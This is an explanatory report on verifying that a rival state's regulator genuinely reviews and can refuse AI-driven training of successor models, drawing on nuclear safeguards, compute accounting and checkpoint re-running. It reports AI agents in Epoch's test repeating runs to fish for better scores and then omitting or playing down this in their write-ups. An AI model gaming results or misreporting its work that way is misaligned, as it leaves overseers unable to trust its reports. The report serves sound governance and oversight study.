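# Verifying that another state's regulator really reviews and restricts AI-driven training of successor models

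## What one state would have to check about another's regulator

States that sign an agreement usually want a way to check whether the others are keeping it, which arms controllers call verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines it as any process that lets member states judge one another's compliance. In the hypothetical agreement considered here, two rival states each promise that a national regulator will assess, and where necessary block, the training runs in which AI systems build their own successors. Each state then needs to know whether the other's regulator does this or approves every run submitted to it. No two states have made such an agreement, and the tools for verifying one are a mix of practices from other fields and untried proposals.

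Suppose State A's regulator announces that it has refused an application from one of the country's large AI companies. The company wanted a few thousand AI agents to develop its next model by proposing experiments, running them and training the result, while a small staff looked on. State B, whose own companies would like to do the same, has to decide whether to believe the announcement. If B believes it, B has a reason to keep refusing such runs at home. Otherwise, each month B holds back may give A a month's lead.

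B has only a press release saying that A's regulator refused a company's application. The same release could follow a sincere refusal, a staged refusal of an application the company never meant seriously, or a refusal the company is already ignoring at a data centre in another province. The technical literature calls A the Prover and B the Verifier; plainer names are the checked state and the checking state. If the promise is mutual, each state has both roles.

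### How much of the work AI already does

Successor training is the training of a new AI model to replace or surpass the one before it. Every leading developer does it continually. It is AI-driven when AI systems do most of the design, experiments or execution. This requires less automation than recursive self-improvement. The *Technical primer* on that subject, published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, defines recursive self-improvement as full automation with no need for human intervention.

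The fullest public figures come from a developer describing its own work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was about four times the output they would manage without AI, and the company suspects that even this is somewhat high.

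Code is only part of building a model. To see how well Claude runs experiments, Anthropic gives each new version code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also set agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not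 transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The figures are less firm on how well models decide what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a Claude model acting as judge rated Mythos Preview's proposed next step better than the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

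METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided evidence on the overall effect in November 2026, drawing on unusually deep access to Anthropic. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explains most of the difference. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, interprets the results as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic had told investors only that it might do so imminently.

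A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had reported a much less impressive result from a test in which the agent must do the whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, without internet access. Each had to invent a technique for improving a model after its main training and beat a strong baseline with it. Epoch compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's reached 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Newer models scored better,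 but their training data probably included the paper on the human method, and they still did not fully solve the task.

The write-ups may matter more to a regulator than the scores. When they were making little progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. While working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up omitted them. If agents like these run the experiments behind an application, they will probably also draft its evidence, and a reviewer who read the file without repeating any of the work could easily be misled.

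I do not think the two bodies of evidence conflict.

Anthropic measured AI doing research under human direction, while Epoch measured AI working without it. Whether AI-driven successor training already exists therefore depends on which part of the definition one emphasizes. At least one company meets or nearly meets the definition for execution, and perhaps for experiments, but not for design. Treaty drafters would have to settle which parts count, because a company could otherwise avoid the rule by keeping a few people nominally in charge of design. They might not have long to do so. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%.

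### Four questions

To resolve its doubt about the refusal, B would have to check whether developers submitted every qualifying run, whether the regulator really assessed each one, whether the assessment determined the decision, and whether the developer obeyed it.

Even an excellent regulator can miss a training run if the company does not apply, and Anthropic argues that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The company could train the successor in a data centre that supposedly serves customers, or split the run into pieces that each fall below the threshold. The regulator's records would then be accurate but omit the run that mattered. Nuclear inspectors distinguish the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness for much this reason. Harack and colleagues apply the distinction to AI, and warn that where states promise to share research, it might be impossible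 to know whether they have done other work in secret.

A regulator may also receive an application for every training run but assess none of them. For example, a staff of five might receive sixty applications a quarter, check only that the forms are complete, and approve all sixty. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving applications without an assessment that could have led to refusal. Another state cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether this is happening, because a regulator that approves everything may have received only sound applications, and one that occasionally refuses an application may do so only to appear rigorous.

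A serious assessment can also have no effect on the decision. Suppose reviewers spend two months testing the agents that would do the training, find that they inflate their results, and recommend refusal in writing. A minister who has promised investors a launch date then calls the head of the agency, and the agency issues the approval the next morning. If B saw only the technical file, it would find first-rate work and miss the minister's intervention.

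Finally, the refusal may be genuine at every level and still have no effect. The company could rename the project and continue, or a military laboratory that the regulator cannot enter could take over the plan and the staff.

Good evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others. If A showed B the refusal letter and even the reviewers' report, B would learn something about the assessment and the decision, but nothing about whether the company obeyed or about runs for which nobody applied. For evidence of submission and obedience, B would look to data centres, which draw power and hold chips that inspectors can count. To judge the quality of the review and its weight in the decision, B would have to rely on documents, emails and people's memories, over which A has a good deal of control.

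### Direct and indirect verification

B could examine the other state's data centres or its regulator. Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, call these direct and indirect verification. A state or international body verifies directly when it examines the regulated activity itself, and indirectly when it examines an intermediary institution, usually a domestic regulator. The inspectors' nationality makes no difference. An international agency with the mandate and staff to inspect AI development would be verifying directly, but if it relied on national regulators to tell it who complied, it would be verifying indirectly.

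The indirect route has precedents outside AI. In civil aviation, shipping and finance, international organisations judge whether states have written common standards into domestic law. States can also send experts to examine one another. Members of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, do this in their mutual evaluations.

Checking states are likely to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information. A state being checked is likely to prefer indirect verification through its own regulator, which can report on compliance while keeping the most valuable secrets at home. But a regulator that can withhold secrets can hide failures equally well, and the checking state cannot tell from outside which it is doing. Since each state is both checker and checked, each will be tempted to ask for entry to the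 other's data centres and to offer only its own regulator's reports in return.

Harack and colleagues leave open whether the Verifier should check directly. Most of their analysis assumes that it does, but they say that readers should not take this as a stance on the political question. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, but as verifiable after five years of serious effort.

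The choice is harder for a promise to review than for many other rules. If the rule were a flat cap on computing, direct verification could in principle replace the regulator, because B could measure the training runs itself. Here the promise is that somebody will judge whether a particular run is safe enough to go ahead, and B can't tell how good that judgement was by counting chips. B has to examine the people who made the judgement or repeat the review itself.

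### What today's regulators can refuse

A's regulator, with its power to refuse a training run, has no counterpart yet in the United States, China or the European Union.

The main American instrument is a voluntary accord that President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agree to run internal controls that track what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, put a dedicated team in charge of those controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and set up a board committee that reads the auditor's reports.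 Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it, and Congress is at an impasse over legislation. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the signatories accept that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". None of the four steps currently gives anyone outside a company a veto over its training.

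Federal testing is also voluntary, and it takes place before release, not before training. The White House does not plan to publish the testing framework, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that outsiders will not learn which models the framework covers or what thresholds it uses. A foreign government trying to verify this testing would therefore not know what a correct decision looks like.

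The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill now before Congress, would apply to training itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. The bill relies more on prohibition than on case-by-case review, so B would have the simpler task of checking whether any forbidden run was under way.

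China has a working review process that applies after training, when a company offers a service to the public. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can hold back a service that has not cleared this process. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. They include rules on training data but do not require a developer to seek permission before a training run.

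Of the three, the EU's AI Act gives a regulator the best chance of learning about a training run early. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the Act's test for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Notice can therefore arrive during training or before it starts. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model, require measures against serious risks, and restrict its availability on the market or recall it. But the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's permission before training, and it does not cover military and national security uses.

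Controls on release are poorly suited to AI-driven successor training because the model doing the training never has to be released. A company could keep its best model in-house, have it build the next one, and repeat the process before it had to apply to anyone for approval. Today B could check whether regulators in Brussels had received a notification, whether regulators in Beijing had received a filing, or whether an American company had hired its auditor. Before either state could make the promise in the opening case, it would have to give some body the power to refuse permission for a training run.

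### Five ways to answer B

One proposal is for state B to largely bypass state A's regulator and check the computing, by comparing what A's AI chips could have done with the uses A has declared and looking for unexplained work. Another is to audit the regulator's legal powers, staff, files and past decisions, much as international bodies audit aviation authorities. A could instead declare its facilities, training runs and regulatory decisions, and accept short-notice inspections whenever B suspects a violation. If B doubts the regulator's judgement, the two states could repeat the review in a neutral data centre, which both have inspected and neither controls alone, to see whether the same evidence leads to the same conclusion. Those who expect rivals to agree to none of this would have B rely on its own intelligence about A and on enough leverage to deter cheating.

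## Why an approval is harder to verify than a stockpile

Nuclear inspection is the most mature model for checking another state's promises, and people who design verification for AI often start from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to weapons. Its methods, called safeguards, work because outsiders can weigh and test nuclear material. State B has no comparable way to measure a decision by State A's regulator.

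### How inspectors check a stockpile

The core method is nuclear material accountancy, which resembles stocktaking in a shop. A plant's operator measures all the nuclear material in a defined area, records everything that enters and leaves, and after some months measures again. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA gives an equation for the discrepancy, which it calls material unaccounted for, or MUF:

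MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there if the records are right.

A hypothetical plant that makes plutonium fuel starts with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg, so its books show 130 kg. Staff then measure everything in the building and find 127 kg. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

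The discrepancy need not mean theft. A plant that handles powders and liquids almost never balances exactly, because measurements are imperfect and some material stays in the equipment. For plutonium fuel plants, the IAEA expects the balance to have a standard deviation of about 0.5%, which is 2 kg when applied to the 400 kg that came in. Inspectors usually want an explanation when a discrepancy exceeds two or three standard deviations, so 3 kg is unremarkable. If staff had found only 121 kg, the discrepancy would be 9 kg, or four and a half standard deviations, and inspectors would want an explanation.

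The 9 kg would also exceed the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Accountancy gets weaker as plants get bigger. In a plant with ten times the throughput, the standard deviation would be 20 kg, so a significant quantity of plutonium could go missing within the measurement error.

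Partly for this reason, inspectors also use seals and cameras. Some seals carry a unique number and markings, and others contain a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening and closing. Cameras record what happens while the inspectors are away. If inspectors measured a container in March and find its seal intact in September, they can usually rely on the March figure. A broken seal does not prove that anybody took anything, but inspectors can find out by measuring again.

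They also take random samples, using a formula for how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of items in the store, β is the risk inspectors accept of missing a diversion, and D is the number of items a state would have to empty to get the amount it wants. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state could get 8 kg by emptying four cans. Inspectors must check 88 cans to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four, or 32 cans for a 50% chance. The state might instead take a little from every can. Any sample would then include tampered cans, but inspectors would need much finer measurements to notice that each was slightly light.

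Sampling also catches false records. An operator can remove plutonium and leave the books unchanged. According to the IAEA, the only way to detect this is to measure the containers and compare the results with the declared values. Inspectors can therefore check the operator's records against evidence the operator did not write.

### Correct and complete declarations

All of this establishes whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where the state says it is and in the right amount. A correct declaration can still be incomplete, meaning that it omits something the state has a duty to declare, such as a whole factory.

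Until the early 1990s the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities. The discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear work in 1991 exposed the flaw in this approach, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Over the next two years the agency's governing bodies reaffirmed that inspectors had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material too. In the four most prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center considered, the IAEA appeared to meet its formal goals for timely detection while the illegal work went on, and it detected violations only in North Korea.

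The remedy was to look beyond the accounts. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which states report more of their nuclear-related activities and inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), the agency came to rely less on routine accounting and more on an analysis of each state's entire nuclear profile. Since 1999 it has been willing to conclude, for some states, that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, based on finding no indications of diversion or undeclared work. The agency says it cannot provide absolute assurance.

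### What an approval lacks

Suppose state A's regulator has approved a run in which AI agents will train their successor, and state B wants to check the approval the way an inspector would check the plutonium plant.

B would first look for quantities that must balance. Plutonium that leaves one building has to end up in another, in waste or in a bomb, which is why the equation works. Nothing similar connects the number of applications, the hours of review and the soundness of the decisions. Approving a training run uses up only reviewers' time. That time is limited, so B might reasonably doubt a staff of five that cleared sixty applications in a quarter. But a staff of two hundred could spend the same quarter writing long reports that nobody intended to act on.

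Computing power can partly substitute for a stockpile, because a state has a finite amount of it. Harack and colleagues point out that the more computing power the checking state can match to declared uses, the less remains for hidden ones, although secret chip production would make the total wrong. But this accounting can't show whether the regulator reviewed an approved run, because the run needs the same chips and electricity whether or not anyone read the application.

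A would also control nearly all the evidence. The company writes the application, perhaps with the help of the agents it wants to use, and the regulator writes the assessment. In Epoch's test, described above, the agents left out or played down the repeated runs behind their best scores when they wrote up their results. An inspector at a fuel plant who doubts a recorded weight can weigh the can. To check the claim "we tested the agents for deception and found none", B would need the agents, the tests and somewhere to run them, and A has reasons to withhold all of these.

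Refusals are even harder to examine than approvals. An approved run eventually produces a model, logs and an electricity bill, while a refused run produces none of these if the company obeys. B might confirm that certain chips stood idle or did other work, but it would see the same thing if the company had never wanted the run and had applied only to give the regulator something to refuse.

Even with full access, B would have to decide whether the judgement was good. Two laboratories that analyse the same plutonium sample should agree within a known margin, and the IAEA publishes target values for that margin. Nobody has published such a margin for judging whether a group of AI agents is safe enough to train its successor. Competent reviewers could read the same file and disagree. If B's experts would have refused a run that A approved, the cause might be bad faith, a different attitude to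 risk or error, and B may not be able to tell which from the file.

The file may also have been fabricated after B announced its visit. Officials could write the minutes of a meeting that never took place, and a current AI model could draft several hundred consistent pages of supporting analysis in an afternoon. The IAEA deals with a related problem at some fuel plants, where operators send their operating data to a "mailbox" in near real time and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice. Operators therefore commit to their figures before they know when anyone will check them. A regulator could file its working papers in the same way, week by week. However, inspectors at the fuel plant also check the figures by measuring the fuel, and B would have no equivalent material to measure.

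The most systematic attempt to carry nuclear methods over to AI has the same gap. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for a counterpart to each in two areas, model development and computing. A regulator's decisions were not one of the areas. Krawec finds that many of the tools depend on measuring nuclear material, though several do not, and discusses three in detail:

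| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Feasibility, according to Krawec | What B would learn about an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent | Possible signs of a run that nobody submitted |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish more about incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium, because it depends on the companies' willingness | Some context, chosen by the company |
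| Itemised inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low, because a central body would need the power to demand it | Whether the declared chips are there, but nothing about the review |

The last column is not Krawec's, and its entries are not very encouraging. The hardware inventory comes closest to real accountancy. It is better than the plutonium version in one respect, because chips can be counted individually. The balance should therefore close at exactly zero, and B could not blame a missing rack on measurement error.

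Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to cross-checking. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with what other sources reveal. B could do this for A's data centres. For A's regulatory decisions, B would have plenty of reports from A but very little from inspectors or other sources, unless somebody talked.

### Proving that nothing overruled the regulator

B also needs to know that no minister pressured the head of the agency, that reviewers had no second set of instructions to approve whatever the national champion sent, and that no exempt laboratory took over a refused project.

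Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one, it may have to supply a large amount of varied evidence, and doubts can remain. They also apply this point to domestic law. A state could show another its statutes and even its enforcement actions, but would have great difficulty showing that it was not secretly overriding them.

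An honest state faces this burden too. If A's minister never called, A has no document to prove it. A could open the minister's phone records, but B could reply that the minister may have used another phone.

Arms controllers face this problem in the nuclear field. They start with declarations, which make definite claims about a limited number of sites, and search separately for omissions. The IAEA's finding of "no indications" is a negative claim of this kind, and it is only as reliable as the search behind it. Nuclear work tends to leave traces. Handling uranium can scatter particles that inspectors may pick up by wiping a surface, even after the equipment has gone. A telephone call between two officials leaves much less evidence, and A's own agencies hold most of it.

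### What a long run of approvals would tell B

Even if B can't see how A's regulator reaches its decisions, B could still count them. A regulator that never refuses anything looks suspicious, and the suspicion should grow with each approval, but it grows slowly.

Suppose that an honest regulator refuses 5% of applications, deciding each one independently, and that a rubber-stamping regulator refuses none. These figures are illustrative, since no regulator of this kind exists. The honest regulator has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of approving 20 applications in a row, so 20 straight approvals are compatible with honest work. If B had thought honest review and rubber-stamping equally likely beforehand, it should now put the chance of rubber-stamping at about 74%, which is a poor basis for accusing a nuclear-armed rival of breaking a treaty.

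B would have to see 59 approvals without a refusal before the probability that an honest regulator would approve them all fell below 5%. Few developers can afford frontier training runs. If six runs a year qualified for review in A, B would have to wait almost ten years. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed refusal rate.

| Share of applications an honest regulator refuses | Chance that it approves 20 in a row | Approvals in a row before that chance falls below 5% | Years needed at six applications a year |
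|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 149 | 25 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 | 10 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 | 5 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 | 2 |

A 5% threshold is also lenient by nuclear standards, because B would wrongly accuse one honest regulator in twenty. The IAEA generally keeps the chance of a false alarm to around 1%. At 1%, B would need 90 approvals, or fifteen years' worth. Inspectors in the plutonium store can open more cans to become more certain, but B can't increase its sample in the same way because it can't make A's companies apply more often.

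The real position is probably worse than the table shows, because nobody knows how often an honest regulator would refuse an application. Companies learn what a strict regulator will reject, so they withdraw weak applications after an informal conversation or amend them until they pass. A very strict regulator might therefore refuse almost nothing, and this test could not distinguish it from one that approves applications without reviewing them. B could, and probably should, also ask for counts of withdrawn and amended applications, but A's regulator would compile those counts.

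The test also assumes that a rubber-stamping regulator never refuses an application. If it refused one application in twenty, choosing projects that their sponsors did not care about, its record would match the honest regulator's however long B watched. A refusal is informative only if B has other reason to think that the applicant wanted the run and that the regulator's objections were serious.

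### Are training runs easier to hide than missile silos?

The comparison so far has assumed that B knows which runs took place, but Anthropic doubts that it would. In June 2026, while considering what a coordinated slowdown would require, Anthropic called training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and gave two further reasons for pessimism. The inputs are general-purpose, so an observer cannot tell from a building full of chips what the chips are for, and the incentive to cheat is enormous, because a developer that continues while others pause could inherit the lead. On this account, the difficulty begins with detecting runs, which is a lower standard than verifying them. Anthropic does not call the task impossible, and cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a success, but it notes that such regimes took decades to build. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic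 Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, accepts the argument and adds that China is unlikely to take part, an obstacle Anthropic never mentions.

Anthropic was writing about a pause, during which B could treat any sign of frontier training in A as a violation. A promise to review runs is harder to verify in one respect, because some large runs would be legal. B would have to work out whether the training it detected belonged to an approved run, a refused one or one that nobody had submitted.

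Still, missile silos make arms control look easier to verify than it often is. A silo is large and fixed, and satellites can photograph it during construction. Nuclear material is much easier to lose track of, as Iraq showed in 1991 and Iran shows now. Inspectors have not been able to return to the Iranian sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The IAEA's estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, dates from 13 June of that year. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan but has not let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know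 exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

States can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a state that is complying. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists this among its lessons from the inspections in Iraq, warning that others may not accept a successful disarmament as real. One reason, according to Harack and colleagues, is that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors, partly because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. An outsider could easily have taken this for evidence of hidden weapons. If A's regulator refuses to open its files, B will likewise be unable to tell from the refusal alone whether A is hiding violations or protecting other secrets.

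Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible, but even if B could see everything inside every data centre in A, it would still not know whether the reviewers had done their job.

Changes to digital evidence can be easier to detect than changes to nuclear material. Harack and colleagues reject the common view that digital things are inherently harder to verify than physical ones, and note that cryptography already supports verification across the internet. A's regulator could give B a cryptographic commitment to each document on the day it was written, a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them. If B later saw the document, it could detect a change of even one character. A seal on a can of plutonium powder gives less assurance, because inspectors must still measure the contents, with some error. Commitments would make it much harder to backdate a file, but they would not stop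 a regulator from inventing a review at the time and committing to that.

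## Checking the computing instead of the regulator

State B could check State A's chips instead of judging its regulator. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. If B can establish what all of A's AI chips did last quarter, it can tell whether a training run that the regulator said it refused took place anyway, without relying on the regulator's documents. If the run did not take place, A gained no lead from it, and B loses nothing by believing the announcement, even if the officials who issued it were careless or insincere.

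The same evidence could expose runs that nobody submitted, and it is harder to forge than a regulator's files.

### Shavit's design

The approach goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a system for verifying rules on large training runs. At random moments, each chip's firmware (the basic software that controls it) would save a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and governments would maintain a directory of who owns each chip. An inspector who found a snapshot could demand the transcript that explains it and test whether the training it describes produces those weights.

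B would not have to inspect every chip. As with the cans of plutonium, it needs a sample large enough to be likely to include one that matters. In simplified form:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Here n is the number of chips to inspect, p is the probability of detection that B wants, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the forbidden run. One of Shavit's cases is a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations spread over a year, which would occupy about 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the company owns 100,000 of them, the run uses 4%. About 95% of those would log a snapshot in any given month, so q is about 3.8%. For a 90% chance of detection, B must inspect roughly 60 chips a year. Small runs are much harder to find. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would occupy only ten chips for a year, and B would have to inspect about 24,000 chips a year.

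Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover the whole world for training runs of about 10^25 operations, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had at the time. The estimate assumed that there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, that each inspector could check 1,000 a year, and that the chips logged their activity accurately. Many chips already sold in 2023 lacked the security features needed for accurate logging, and an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can usually defeat such features. Shavit argued that tampering would leave damage that inspectors could find.

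### Balancing the account for 100,000 chips

Later designs rely less on the chips' own logs and more on compute accounting, which compares the chips' capacity with their declared uses. Suppose A has 100,000 AI chips and B wants to account for their use over the past 90 days.

A first registers the chips by giving B a list of their serial numbers, owners and locations, which B compares with manufacturers' records. Few factories can make such chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023, by Shavit's count), so counting the total is feasible, although the records would not show where smuggled chips ended up. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list, and fit seals and cameras so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed.

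Next, B calculates how much work the chips could have done:

100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The 0.40 is the utilisation, or the share of a chip's theoretical speed that real work achieves.

A's companies then declare what they used the chips for, such as approved training runs, experiments and answering customers' queries. B checks a sample of the declarations and adds up the work it accepts. Say this comes to 95% of the total.

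B still has to investigate the remaining 5%. The explanation may be innocent, since chips fail, jobs crash, and companies keep spare capacity for busy hours. But 5% of the total is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, enough for a complete training run above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. To rule out such a run, B would have to account for all but 3.2% of the computing, or all but 0.3% if A had a million chips.

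Inspectors can count chips exactly, but they have to estimate operations. If A's engineers achieved 42% utilisation and B assumed 40%, the chips did 5% more work than B believed, which is enough to hide the run. A treaty could set a higher threshold than the EU's to give B a larger margin for error, although more efficient training methods would gradually reduce that margin.

### Six layers of evidence

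*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed plan for closing such gaps. B would have to establish that the declared work took place, that it had the properties the rules require, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that A has no hidden ones. A could cheat by getting past only the weakest of these checks.

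Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. Security features built into A's chips would give B the clearest view of what the chips did, but such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules despite its high certification. B could instead attach separate devices to A's existing chips, either network taps that copy the data passing between them or sensors that measure things like power draw. A precise system might need one device per chip, or millions in total.

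The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need little new technology and could also expose people who tamper with the taps and sensors. But a small, loyal and closely watched team may keep a secret. Baker and colleagues also warn that fewer people could know about a run as AI takes over the work, which is a serious weakness when the runs are AI-driven.

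### Counting operations, including repeated ones

No sensor directly measures how many operations a chip has performed. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload and how well engineers have tuned it. They offer three ways to work out the number of operations.

B could count the hours that A's chips were active and assume that A ran its declared work efficiently. This stops A from claiming that the work ran slowly and using the spare time for something else, but it can make an honest state look as if it is cheating. Suppose A truthfully declares all of its 3.1 × 10^26 operations, which it ran at 40% utilisation, while B cautiously assumes that A could have reached 50%. B would expect the work to take 173 million chip-hours, but the chips were active for 216 million, so a fifth of the time would appear unexplained. Baker and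 colleagues suggest that B could help A reach the assumed efficiency, but that would mean teaching a rival to train models faster.

B could also estimate operations from electricity use, but the estimate would include duplicated work. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because fetching the stored result would take longer. Engineers distinguish model operations, which count each calculation once, from hardware operations, which include the repeats. If A declares 100 units of unique work and B estimates 130 from its measurements, the other 30 could be repeats or a secret job. Baker and colleagues propose that the treaty cap the ratio of hardware to model operations. The strictest cap, a ratio of one, would forbid repeats and make training considerably less efficient. Answering users' queries, known as inference, normally involves no such repetition, so this is mostly a problem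 for training.

A company could also inflate the work it declares by listing the same job twice. B can search the declarations for near-duplicates and require companies to reuse stored results where reasonable. It is harder to catch a company that declares code containing useless calculations, skips them when it runs the code, and uses the saved time for something else.

Even a perfect power meter leaves a lot of uncertainty about hidden computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much a meter could fail to rule out. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. As an invented example, suppose 100 units of declared work could plausibly use anything from 100 to 130 joules. A does the work with 100 joules, but B must accept any reading up to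 130. If each unit of hidden work uses half a joule, A can do 60 units with the spare 30 joules. The power used by fans and idle equipment adds to the uncertainty.

Using measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that the worst-case hidden work was 1.16 times everything the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a less precise format that runs twice as fast. It is an upper limit that combines several worst cases, and a cheat might not manage them all at once, but one schedule they constructed still hid at least 0.41 times the machine's declared-format capacity. When they let the checking state re-run the declared work under the conditions it had observed, and added other tight restrictions, the limit fell to 0.059. A's 100,000 chips could theoretically perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations in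 90 days at full speed. If the same fraction applied to them, up to 4.6 × 10^25 operations could still be hidden from the meter, more than four times the EU threshold.

The third method compares the chips' physical behaviour over time, such as their power use, with what the declared work should produce.

### Re-running samples of declared work

All three methods depend on the declared work being real. To check a training run, B could pick pairs of consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model), repeat the training from the earlier one, and compare the result with the later one. This takes far less computing than repeating the whole run. The developer would not want B to see its data or weights, so the test would have to happen somewhere both states trust, such as a neutral data centre.

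An exact match is unlikely even if the developer is honest. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, and these differences accumulate, so two repetitions of the same training gradually diverge. B must therefore accept an approximate match, which makes forgery easier. In a "glueing" attack, a developer joins pieces of different runs and presents them as one. Only the joins would look wrong, and a random sample would probably miss them.

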